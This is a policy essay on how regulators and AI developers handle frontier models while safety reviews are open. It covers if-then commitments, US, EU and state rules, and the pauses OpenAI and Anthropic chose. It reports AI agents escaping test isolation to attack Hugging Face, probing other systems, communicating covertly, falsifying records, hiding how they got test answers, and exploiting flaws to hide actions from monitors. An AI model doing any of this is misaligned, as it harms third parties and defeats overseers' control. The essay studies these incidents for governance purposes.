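Deadlines can also rush officials who don't want to delay. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data.

US rules for trials of new drugs in people combine the two approaches. A company may start a trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", for which it must give reasons. An official who sees a danger can stop the trial without first going to court. Anyone who sets a deadline for reviewing AI, including the 30-day US review of AI models, also has to decide whether a developer may proceed if the reviewer doesn't respond in time, and what power officials have to stop it.

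The end of a review period also doesn't show whether the product is harmless. The US authorities let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued eight years later to undo the purchase, without success so far. Automatic approval at a deadline is therefore riskier if the decision is hard to reverse, as it is when a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Promises made in advance

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes the usual form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. People then argue about how to respond before anyone knows whose model is affected or how much money a delay would cost. In 1976, by contrast, US officials had never agreed on what evidence would make them stop the swine flu programme.

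The earlier example of a model that can advise on making biological or chemical weapons comes from Karnofsky. He makes it more precise by imagining a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The threshold might be a greater than 10% chance that the model's advice would enable such a person to succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers have to use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to perform harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more cheaply, ask the model questions that an expert adviser should be able to answer. The substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well below the threshold, but one that passes hasn't necessarily reached it.

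Even a good experiment may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose 30 volunteers attempt the laboratory task with a model's help and two succeed. That is 7%, but the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, which makes the safeguards mandatory when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons. The promise led to early action at least once, in May 2025, when the company activated its next set of safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its models had reached the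 capability level that required them.

But the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

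In February 2026, Anthropic restructured the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It kept its existing safeguards, turned some of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk. It argued that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. It also acknowledged that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

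The old promise always had an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in 2024, and he later led the work on the new policy at Anthropic. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to change a lot and to work mainly by leading to regulation.

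The critics are right that the main weakness of if-then commitments is that companies can revise them under pressure. The value of a commitment comes from deciding before the pressure begins, and a company that can back out has only postponed the decision. Regulation would help, as Karnofsky argued in 2024, though legislators can also give way, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. A weaker remedy is to require several months' public notice before a company relaxes a threshold, and to bar it from doing so while it is testing a model against that threshold. Somebody outside the company could also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would remove most of the company's incentive to keep quiet about it.

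*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers honour the thresholds they would have set a few years ago. It argues that models have already met several conditions that would have seemed alarming in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour. This is a useful check against gradually getting used to danger. However, people in 2020 might have set some thresholds badly, and nobody can now say exactly what they would have promised. If-then commitments also work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, as Karnofsky acknowledges, because there may be no single moment to act.

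### Steps that are cheap to get wrong

Some measures impose so little burden that they are worth taking even if the danger probably isn't real. By the earlier rule, if a measure imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100, a probability of about 1% that the danger is real is enough to justify it.

Preserving records is the clearest example, because lost records can't be recovered. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes accidents between 2003 and 2018 in which cockpit voice recorders erased vital audio before investigators could reach it. The board asked for longer recordings in 2018, but the recorder on the Boeing 737-9 that lost its door plug in January 2024 also overwrote the sound of the accident. AI companies can keep far more than the two hours of audio that recorder held, but they need to start before anyone knows which records matter. Stored conversations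 may contain users' private information, so a sensible rule would restrict access to them and require companies to delete them after a set period unless an investigator asks for them.

Reporting incidents takes almost as little effort, but somebody has to read the reports. The 85 close encounters near the Washington airport were all on record before the collision, and the board criticised the FAA in its final findings for failing to review the available data. People also report more when reporting does not automatically lead to punishment. US pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

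Whistleblower protection matters when a company's official account is incomplete. California's regulator learned from another agency that the Cruise taxi had moved a second time, and might otherwise never have asked for the full video. An AI company's regulator may have no second source except an employee. Some employees will be mistaken or have a grudge, which is a reason to let them report confidentially to an authority that can check the claim before anyone acts on it publicly.

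### Fairness to the party under investigation

Stronger measures can seriously harm a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, so the company deserves a quick chance to show that the danger isn't real or that a milder measure would suffice. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The US Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before getting one.

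Cruise had better terms, with five days to request a hearing that the department then had to hold within 21 days, though the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. A developer may replace a frontier model within two months, so even three weeks is a considerable part of the model's useful life. A regulator that suspends a model should be ready to defend the decision within days, and should tell the developer at the outset what evidence would end the suspension.

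An interim measure should also not be treated as a finding of fault. The NTSB assigns no blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies can therefore cooperate with less fear that the report will be used against them, and victims can still prove their case with other evidence. A regulator that has to punish as well as protect can't offer the same assurance, but it can leave accusations of dishonesty out of an emergency order unless they are relevant to the danger. The California department arguably had to include its accusation, since it could not judge the cars' safety without reliable information from Cruise.

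Nobody normally compensates a company for a precaution that proves unnecessary. If governments had to pay, they might become too timid to act. But in US federal courts, a company that obtains a preliminary injunction against a rival must usually provide security, which the court can use to compensate the rival if the injunction was wrong. Lawmakers could require the same security from an AI developer that asks a regulator to hold back a competitor's model.

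## What do current AI rules require while a review is open?

Current AI rules seldom require a developer to wait for a review. In the United States and the EU, a company may sell a frontier model while officials are still testing it or investigating an incident it caused. Authorities can sometimes stop the model before the review ends. The US government did so in June 2026 with export controls, which Congress had designed for other purposes.

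| Jurisdiction | Must the developer wait? | Can an authority stop the model before the findings? | What if the review runs late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No, but the government asks for up to 30 days | Yes, through export controls | The developer may legally go ahead |
| European Union | No | Arguably, by requesting a restriction backed by fines | The model stays on sale |
| California, joined in 2027 by New York and Illinois | No | Their laws rely on reports and penalties instead | The model stays on sale |

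### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and officials choose together. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

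The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although people often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before everyone else, and it doesn't require officials to reach a verdict by day 30. If officials are still testing by then, the developer may go ahead, because taking part is voluntary.

According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House first proposed 90 days and shortened the period after concerns about American competitiveness. Thirty days is probably enough to measure many capabilities, but not to explain why a model misbehaves. AISI took 87 days to publish a partial explanation of Mythos 5's attack, even though it already had the records.

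The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money for the work. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

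### Who can block a release?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

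The government did not publish the order or its reasons. By Anthropic's account, reported in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. In a statement quoted by LBC, the company said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the evidence.

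The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security, is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The act also exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's robotaxis, it published its reasons and had to offer a prompt hearing.

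The restrictions eased in stages. *The Once and Future Fable 5* records that more than 100 American institutions regained Mythos around the start of July, while the public was still waiting for Fable. On 26 June, OpenAI had also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the model as awaiting government approval. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials had also begun deciding which organisations get early access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

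### Is it a licence in all but name?

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

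Conner had argued this point in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now effectively licenses models because it sets the standard and influences who gets early access and when the public gets the model. A company that has seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

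The administration can reply that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to wait. The June suspension also can't have punished Anthropic for rejecting the framework, because the framework did not exist yet. Conner concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate. No company has publicly tested what would happen if it declined the review and released its model.

Conner's description seems right about the effect, though companies would be better off in some respects under an ordinary licence, since applicants can usually read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against a refusal. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed the framework mainly to large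 companies and largely left out open-source developers, who may have to guess at the rules.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. Neither risk justifies concealing who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to have the tests checked while keeping them secret. At present, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Government-sponsored research centres with security clearance could assess the work, and the standards agency NIST could publish criteria for trusted partners. The Federation considers the extra time manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities, but even a week is a large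 part of a 30-day review.

The government has since sought further voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that emphasises internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but this deadline doesn't commit them to hold back a model until the auditors report.

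### Congress and the unfinished inquiries

Several senators asked the administration in August what process and standards it used to restrict models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving companies' incentive to build American models while still letting the government act quickly.

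Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September about the summer's break-ins. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, wanted to make companies liable for recklessly designed agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

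Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety group Apollo Research, asked Congress to require tests during development and internal use, and to make companies preserve their agents' written reasoning. Paul Ohm, a law professor, pointed out that consumer protection law and state liability law could already cover some of the damage. Criminal hacking laws are harder to apply, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote for human defendants. He also recommended strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove the developer was careless.

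The main argument against legislating was competition with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and said that the government already had great power over these companies. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft rules first, some of which Congress could then make law.

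Supporters of legislation answered that promises would not be enough. Senator Andy Kim wanted outside input so that the companies' commitments would not be "empty declarations". Senator Maria Cantwell called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill for a testing programme at the Energy Department. Hawley was glad the administration was already doing some of this informally, but he wanted a law to ensure it continued.

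Neither side's case depended much on what the unfinished inquiries would find. If Johnson objects to regulation because of China, a full explanation of the attack on Hugging Face would not address his concern, so waiting for one would not help him decide. His argument is strongest against a moratorium, which could let a rival catch up for good, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes little of a developer's time. Trump was right that existing powers can stop a model, as Anthropic had found in June, but that episode also supports Hawley's wish for a clearer process.

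The findings would matter more for detailed safety standards. If investigators learned that companies' training had rewarded agents too strongly for finishing tasks, a standard that dealt only with isolating test systems would not address the cause. Congress could still create a regulator and start collecting reports now, and let the regulator write the detailed standards later.

In September, Senate negotiators considered a draft bill that would have gone further by imposing a duty of care on companies and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore,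 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Three broader proposals were before Congress by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
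| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The government approves the release | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Yes |

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, explains that the July version of the bill already let the government provisionally suspend a model before a review had ended, after only a preliminary determination. The bill also overrode state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would do so immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace those laws as a check on companies would take years to establish. The group also complained that developers would still decide whether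 to release a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI Act has a similar delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that replaces its model every two months would release nine versions before the standards applied. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and write the rules, and the emergency power would be especially important during that period.

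None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to use its powers over frontier models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change that date. Four of the Act's articles matter most while a review is open.

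| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request steps to comply or reduce a risk, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The request is necessary and appropriate |
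| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules, or refused one of the requests above, intentionally or negligently |

A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce such a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set that condition for requests to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore argue that it may ask for a restriction before an evaluation ends, though it would have to show that this was necessary. No court has ruled on the question.

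The Act keeps protection fairly separate from punishment. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. Before requesting a safety measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", and if the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. This could be much faster than a fine. However, the four articles set no deadline for finishing an investigation, and opening one does not oblige the company to stop anything.

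### From the July attack to the December decision

The Commission's powers began three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the duties for providers of the most capable models had applied for a year. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

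Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests on 9 and 14 October without naming the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If formal cases open in December or January, they will come about five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies have released new models since the attack, and nothing in the proceedings prevented them from doing so.

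The cases may depend on whether the exemption for research covers the break-ins. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case can point out that lawmakers wanted companies to look for dangers before release, and that companies may test less if they fear a fine when a test goes wrong.

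Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this reading, since it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Some of the models were also no longer awaiting release. OpenAI had begun giving partners access to GPT-5.6 in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack.

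The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exception fits these cases badly. The Act defines such a test as one that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies meant to keep their agents inside one. The argument based on development duties is probably better, at least for models already on the EU market. For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the case for the exemption looks stronger.

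Even if the Commission wins that argument, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would not stop tests inside the company. The Commission would need to get the company to isolate those tests better, perhaps through a binding commitment.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists a reporting deadline of 72 hours and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

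Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, but not until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The other two have no such requirement. The audit requirement will begin almost a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face.

The deadlines matter only if an incident qualifies. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts. The definition in SB 53 makes that unsurprising. It covers four kinds of incident:

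- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with them or stealing them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

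Nobody died or was hurt in the attack, and it caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion, so only the last kind could have applied. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records and tried to hide how they had obtained test answers. People could disagree about whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has a reason to decide that the risk was not materially higher.

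New York's shorter deadline does little about this problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's and New York's definitions can require actual harm, whereas an earlier federal draft did not. The FRONTIER Act took the federal approach further. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of its four triggers would require no harm. A state that requires a report only after an injury will learn about many dangerous failures from newspapers or the victims.

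### Learning from near misses

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published seven proposals in September 2026 to close such gaps. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would then require an independent investigation. Neither the EU nor California currently requires one, and METR's investigators could study OpenAI's records only because the company invited them.

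Two further proposals would make such investigations easier by requiring developers to keep specified data and by creating more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, authorities would check that they did, and the whole industry would learn the lessons. Finally, a trial "safe harbour" would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and candidly.

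Developers can object that nobody knows what counts as a near miss. An agent may try a forbidden action thousands of times and fail because the safeguards work. If one in a million of the 481 million records that Anthropic searched had counted as a near miss, the company would have had to file about 480 reports. A regulator with a small staff could easily overlook the important ones, as the FAA overlooked the warning signs near Washington's airport. A narrower trigger would help, such as requiring a report whenever an agent reaches a real outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage.

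Few outsiders can investigate an AI company without depending on it for access or computing power, as METR's team did at OpenAI. Investigators would also see trade secrets and security weaknesses that could help attackers. These are good reasons to limit compulsory investigations to serious cases and keep parts of the findings confidential, but weaker reasons to let the company choose the investigators and the questions, as OpenAI did in July.

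The safe harbour could also let a company escape a deserved penalty by confessing quickly. Lawmakers could protect the act of reporting but still let regulators punish the conduct if they prove it with other evidence. Such limited protection might not persuade a company's lawyers, which is a good reason to pilot it first.

People who want stricter rules can object that the proposals would make investigations more frequent and more thorough without changing the default. A developer could still keep running the model until the investigators had finished.

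## Should a frontier model be released or kept running while a review is open?

The law rarely settles this question, so developers mostly decide for themselves. Three times in 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work on advanced models after a security incident and later restarted it based on its own evidence.

### OpenAI's three restarts

In early July, OpenAI's agents disrupted an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team began responding on 5 July, removing the unauthorised access it knew about and rebuilding the service. The company then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access, and within days they were attacking Hugging Face.

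When OpenAI restarted the evaluations, it did not yet understand that agents it meant to keep apart had been communicating for weeks. Another team had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the messages or how much they mattered. They could have found out by asking other teams whether they had seen similar behavior, which would probably have taken a day or two. The answer could have changed the decision to restart, because fixing the known weaknesses was enough if the cause was a fault in one service, but not if agents were actively looking for ways out.

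| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | Its evidence for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations, around 5 July | By 8 July | The security team had fixed the weaknesses it knew about |
| Training of its latest models intended for release, in late July | After two weeks | Staff had strengthened the research systems, attacked them as a test and extended monitoring |
| Training and all other running of its most capable models, by 25 September | 1 October | Teams of AI agents had tried to break out, and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found |

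The July pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. It moved safety research to more secure systems first. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, but work on customer products had continued throughout, as Fortune (2026) reported.

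On 20 September, another agent gained unauthorised access to the internet during a test. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. They failed to prevent this breach, but it seems to have been much less serious, since the agent only sent queries to a public chatbot. Better safeguards may have limited the damage, or OpenAI may have been lucky. Transluce, an independent research firm, also found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

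OpenAI gave two versions of what would end the second pause. In its technical report, it promised to validate that the gap was closed and to carry out further simulated attacks. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it said it would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place. Outsiders could check whether the gap was closed but not whether the company was confident.

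The evidence improved from one restart to the next. In early July, OpenAI had fixed only the weaknesses it knew about. By the end of September, it was also searching for unknown ones and had barred internet access. But a search by the company's own agents can't show that no weaknesses remain. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several more, found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it used, but they had not verified this. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks few people outside the company could have questioned the decision.

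### Anthropic's precautions

Anthropic has twice imposed precautions on a new model before anyone knew whether the model needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier model had. These made it harder to get help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and to steal the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but the model did so much better on the key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the company could not rule out the need. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article critical of the company, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons.

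Customers gave up little, because they could use Opus 4 from the first day and the filters withheld answers only on a narrow range of subjects. Such filters do sometimes block legitimate research questions too. Later evidence never settled whether the precaution was necessary, since the laboratory trial Anthropic supported was inconclusive. The decision was still sensible, because missing a real danger could have contributed to many deaths, which is far worse than wasting some computing power and frustrating some biologists.

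In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, from the public and gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their own systems. Nobody knew how soon attackers would have a similar model, or how well safeguards would hold if anyone could buy access. In June the company released a safer version of Mythos, a launch its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

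Events since then support the concern about models of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests came from Mythos 5, a later model in the same family. But this doesn't show how much damage Mythos Preview would have done if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April. Limiting outside access also did nothing to prevent the model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared while Anthropic was using it internally.

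OpenAI took a similar precaution on 7 August, when it decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It slowed the release and, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), halted some internal activities involving the model. The evidence was preliminary, but AISI's simulations later gave the decision some support, with GPT-6 Astra attempting an attack in about a third of its runs.

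In these cases, uncertainty about a danger was enough to trigger precautions. A company could instead require proof of danger before it holds a model back. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that an OpenAI post about safety leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that follows such a rule releases models by default, so the weaker its tests are, the more often it will release a dangerous one.

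### What staged release adds

Brundage was also defending OpenAI's staged release of an earlier model, GPT-2. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because it looks harmless now, but the delay ended after nine months, and researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime.

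This was a staged release, which gives a few people access first and widens it as evidence comes in. Companies now usually do this by choosing the first users rather than by starting with a smaller model. The earlier example of a model awaiting release shows when a staged release is worthwhile. The model brings 20 units of benefit a month and has a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm. Releasing it at once is worth 140 units, and waiting two months for a test is worth 146.

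Now suppose that the company gives the model to selected users during those two months, and that they account for 40% of the benefit but only 10% of the risk. This adds

> 2 × 20 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 16 − 10 = 6,

which raises the value of waiting from 146 to 152.

This calculation treats exposure during the trial and after full release as separate, as if a flaw could do its damage twice. If the damage can happen only once, staged release is worth about 2 units more. The calculation also assumes that the company learns nothing from the trial. If the first users discover half of the flaws that the test misses, the company avoids another 10 units of expected damage and gives up 2 units of benefit, which brings the total to 160.

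The advantage depends on choosing users who bring a lot of benefit for little risk. Hospitals and security teams with a record of handling sensitive tools are good candidates. A company that picks its largest customers may get most of the revenue without reducing the risk much. If the selected users accounted for more than 16% of the risk, the trial would do more harm than good unless the company learned something from it. The same is true if the chance of a flaw is above 16%, and the company should then keep the model in-house until the test ends.

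### Reasons to hold back and reasons to go ahead

The weaker a test is, the less reason there is to wait for its result. In the example, waiting was no longer worthwhile once the test caught only half of the flaws. People who want to hold a model back usually point out that the tests are weak, and they are right that a clean result proves little. But weak tests are a better argument for limiting who can use a model, and for what, than for postponing its release until the tests are finished. Holding it back completely makes more sense if the possible harm is so severe that even a small chance of it outweighs several months of benefit.

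The lost benefits can be serious too, especially for people defending computer systems. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself against an attack in July, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The US export restrictions in June cut off more than 100 American institutions from Mythos for two or three weeks, which gave attackers an advantage if they had other tools. Giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did in April, meets most of this objection, but it doesn't help small organisations that are never given early access.

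Developers also argue that they learn from use. This is true for some harms, but OpenAI's experience shows that a company learns from use only if it monitors that use. Its agents had been communicating without permission since May, and the company learned very little from this over two months because its monitoring did not cover the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since the company improved the monitoring with hindsight from the same incident.

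A final reason to go ahead is that rivals may not wait. If they don't, a developer that does wait could lose customers and influence without making anyone safer.

### Does it help if only one developer waits?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating, but each gains by refusing to, whatever the other does. Two AI companies might both prefer a slower race, yet each would gain customers by continuing while the other paused.

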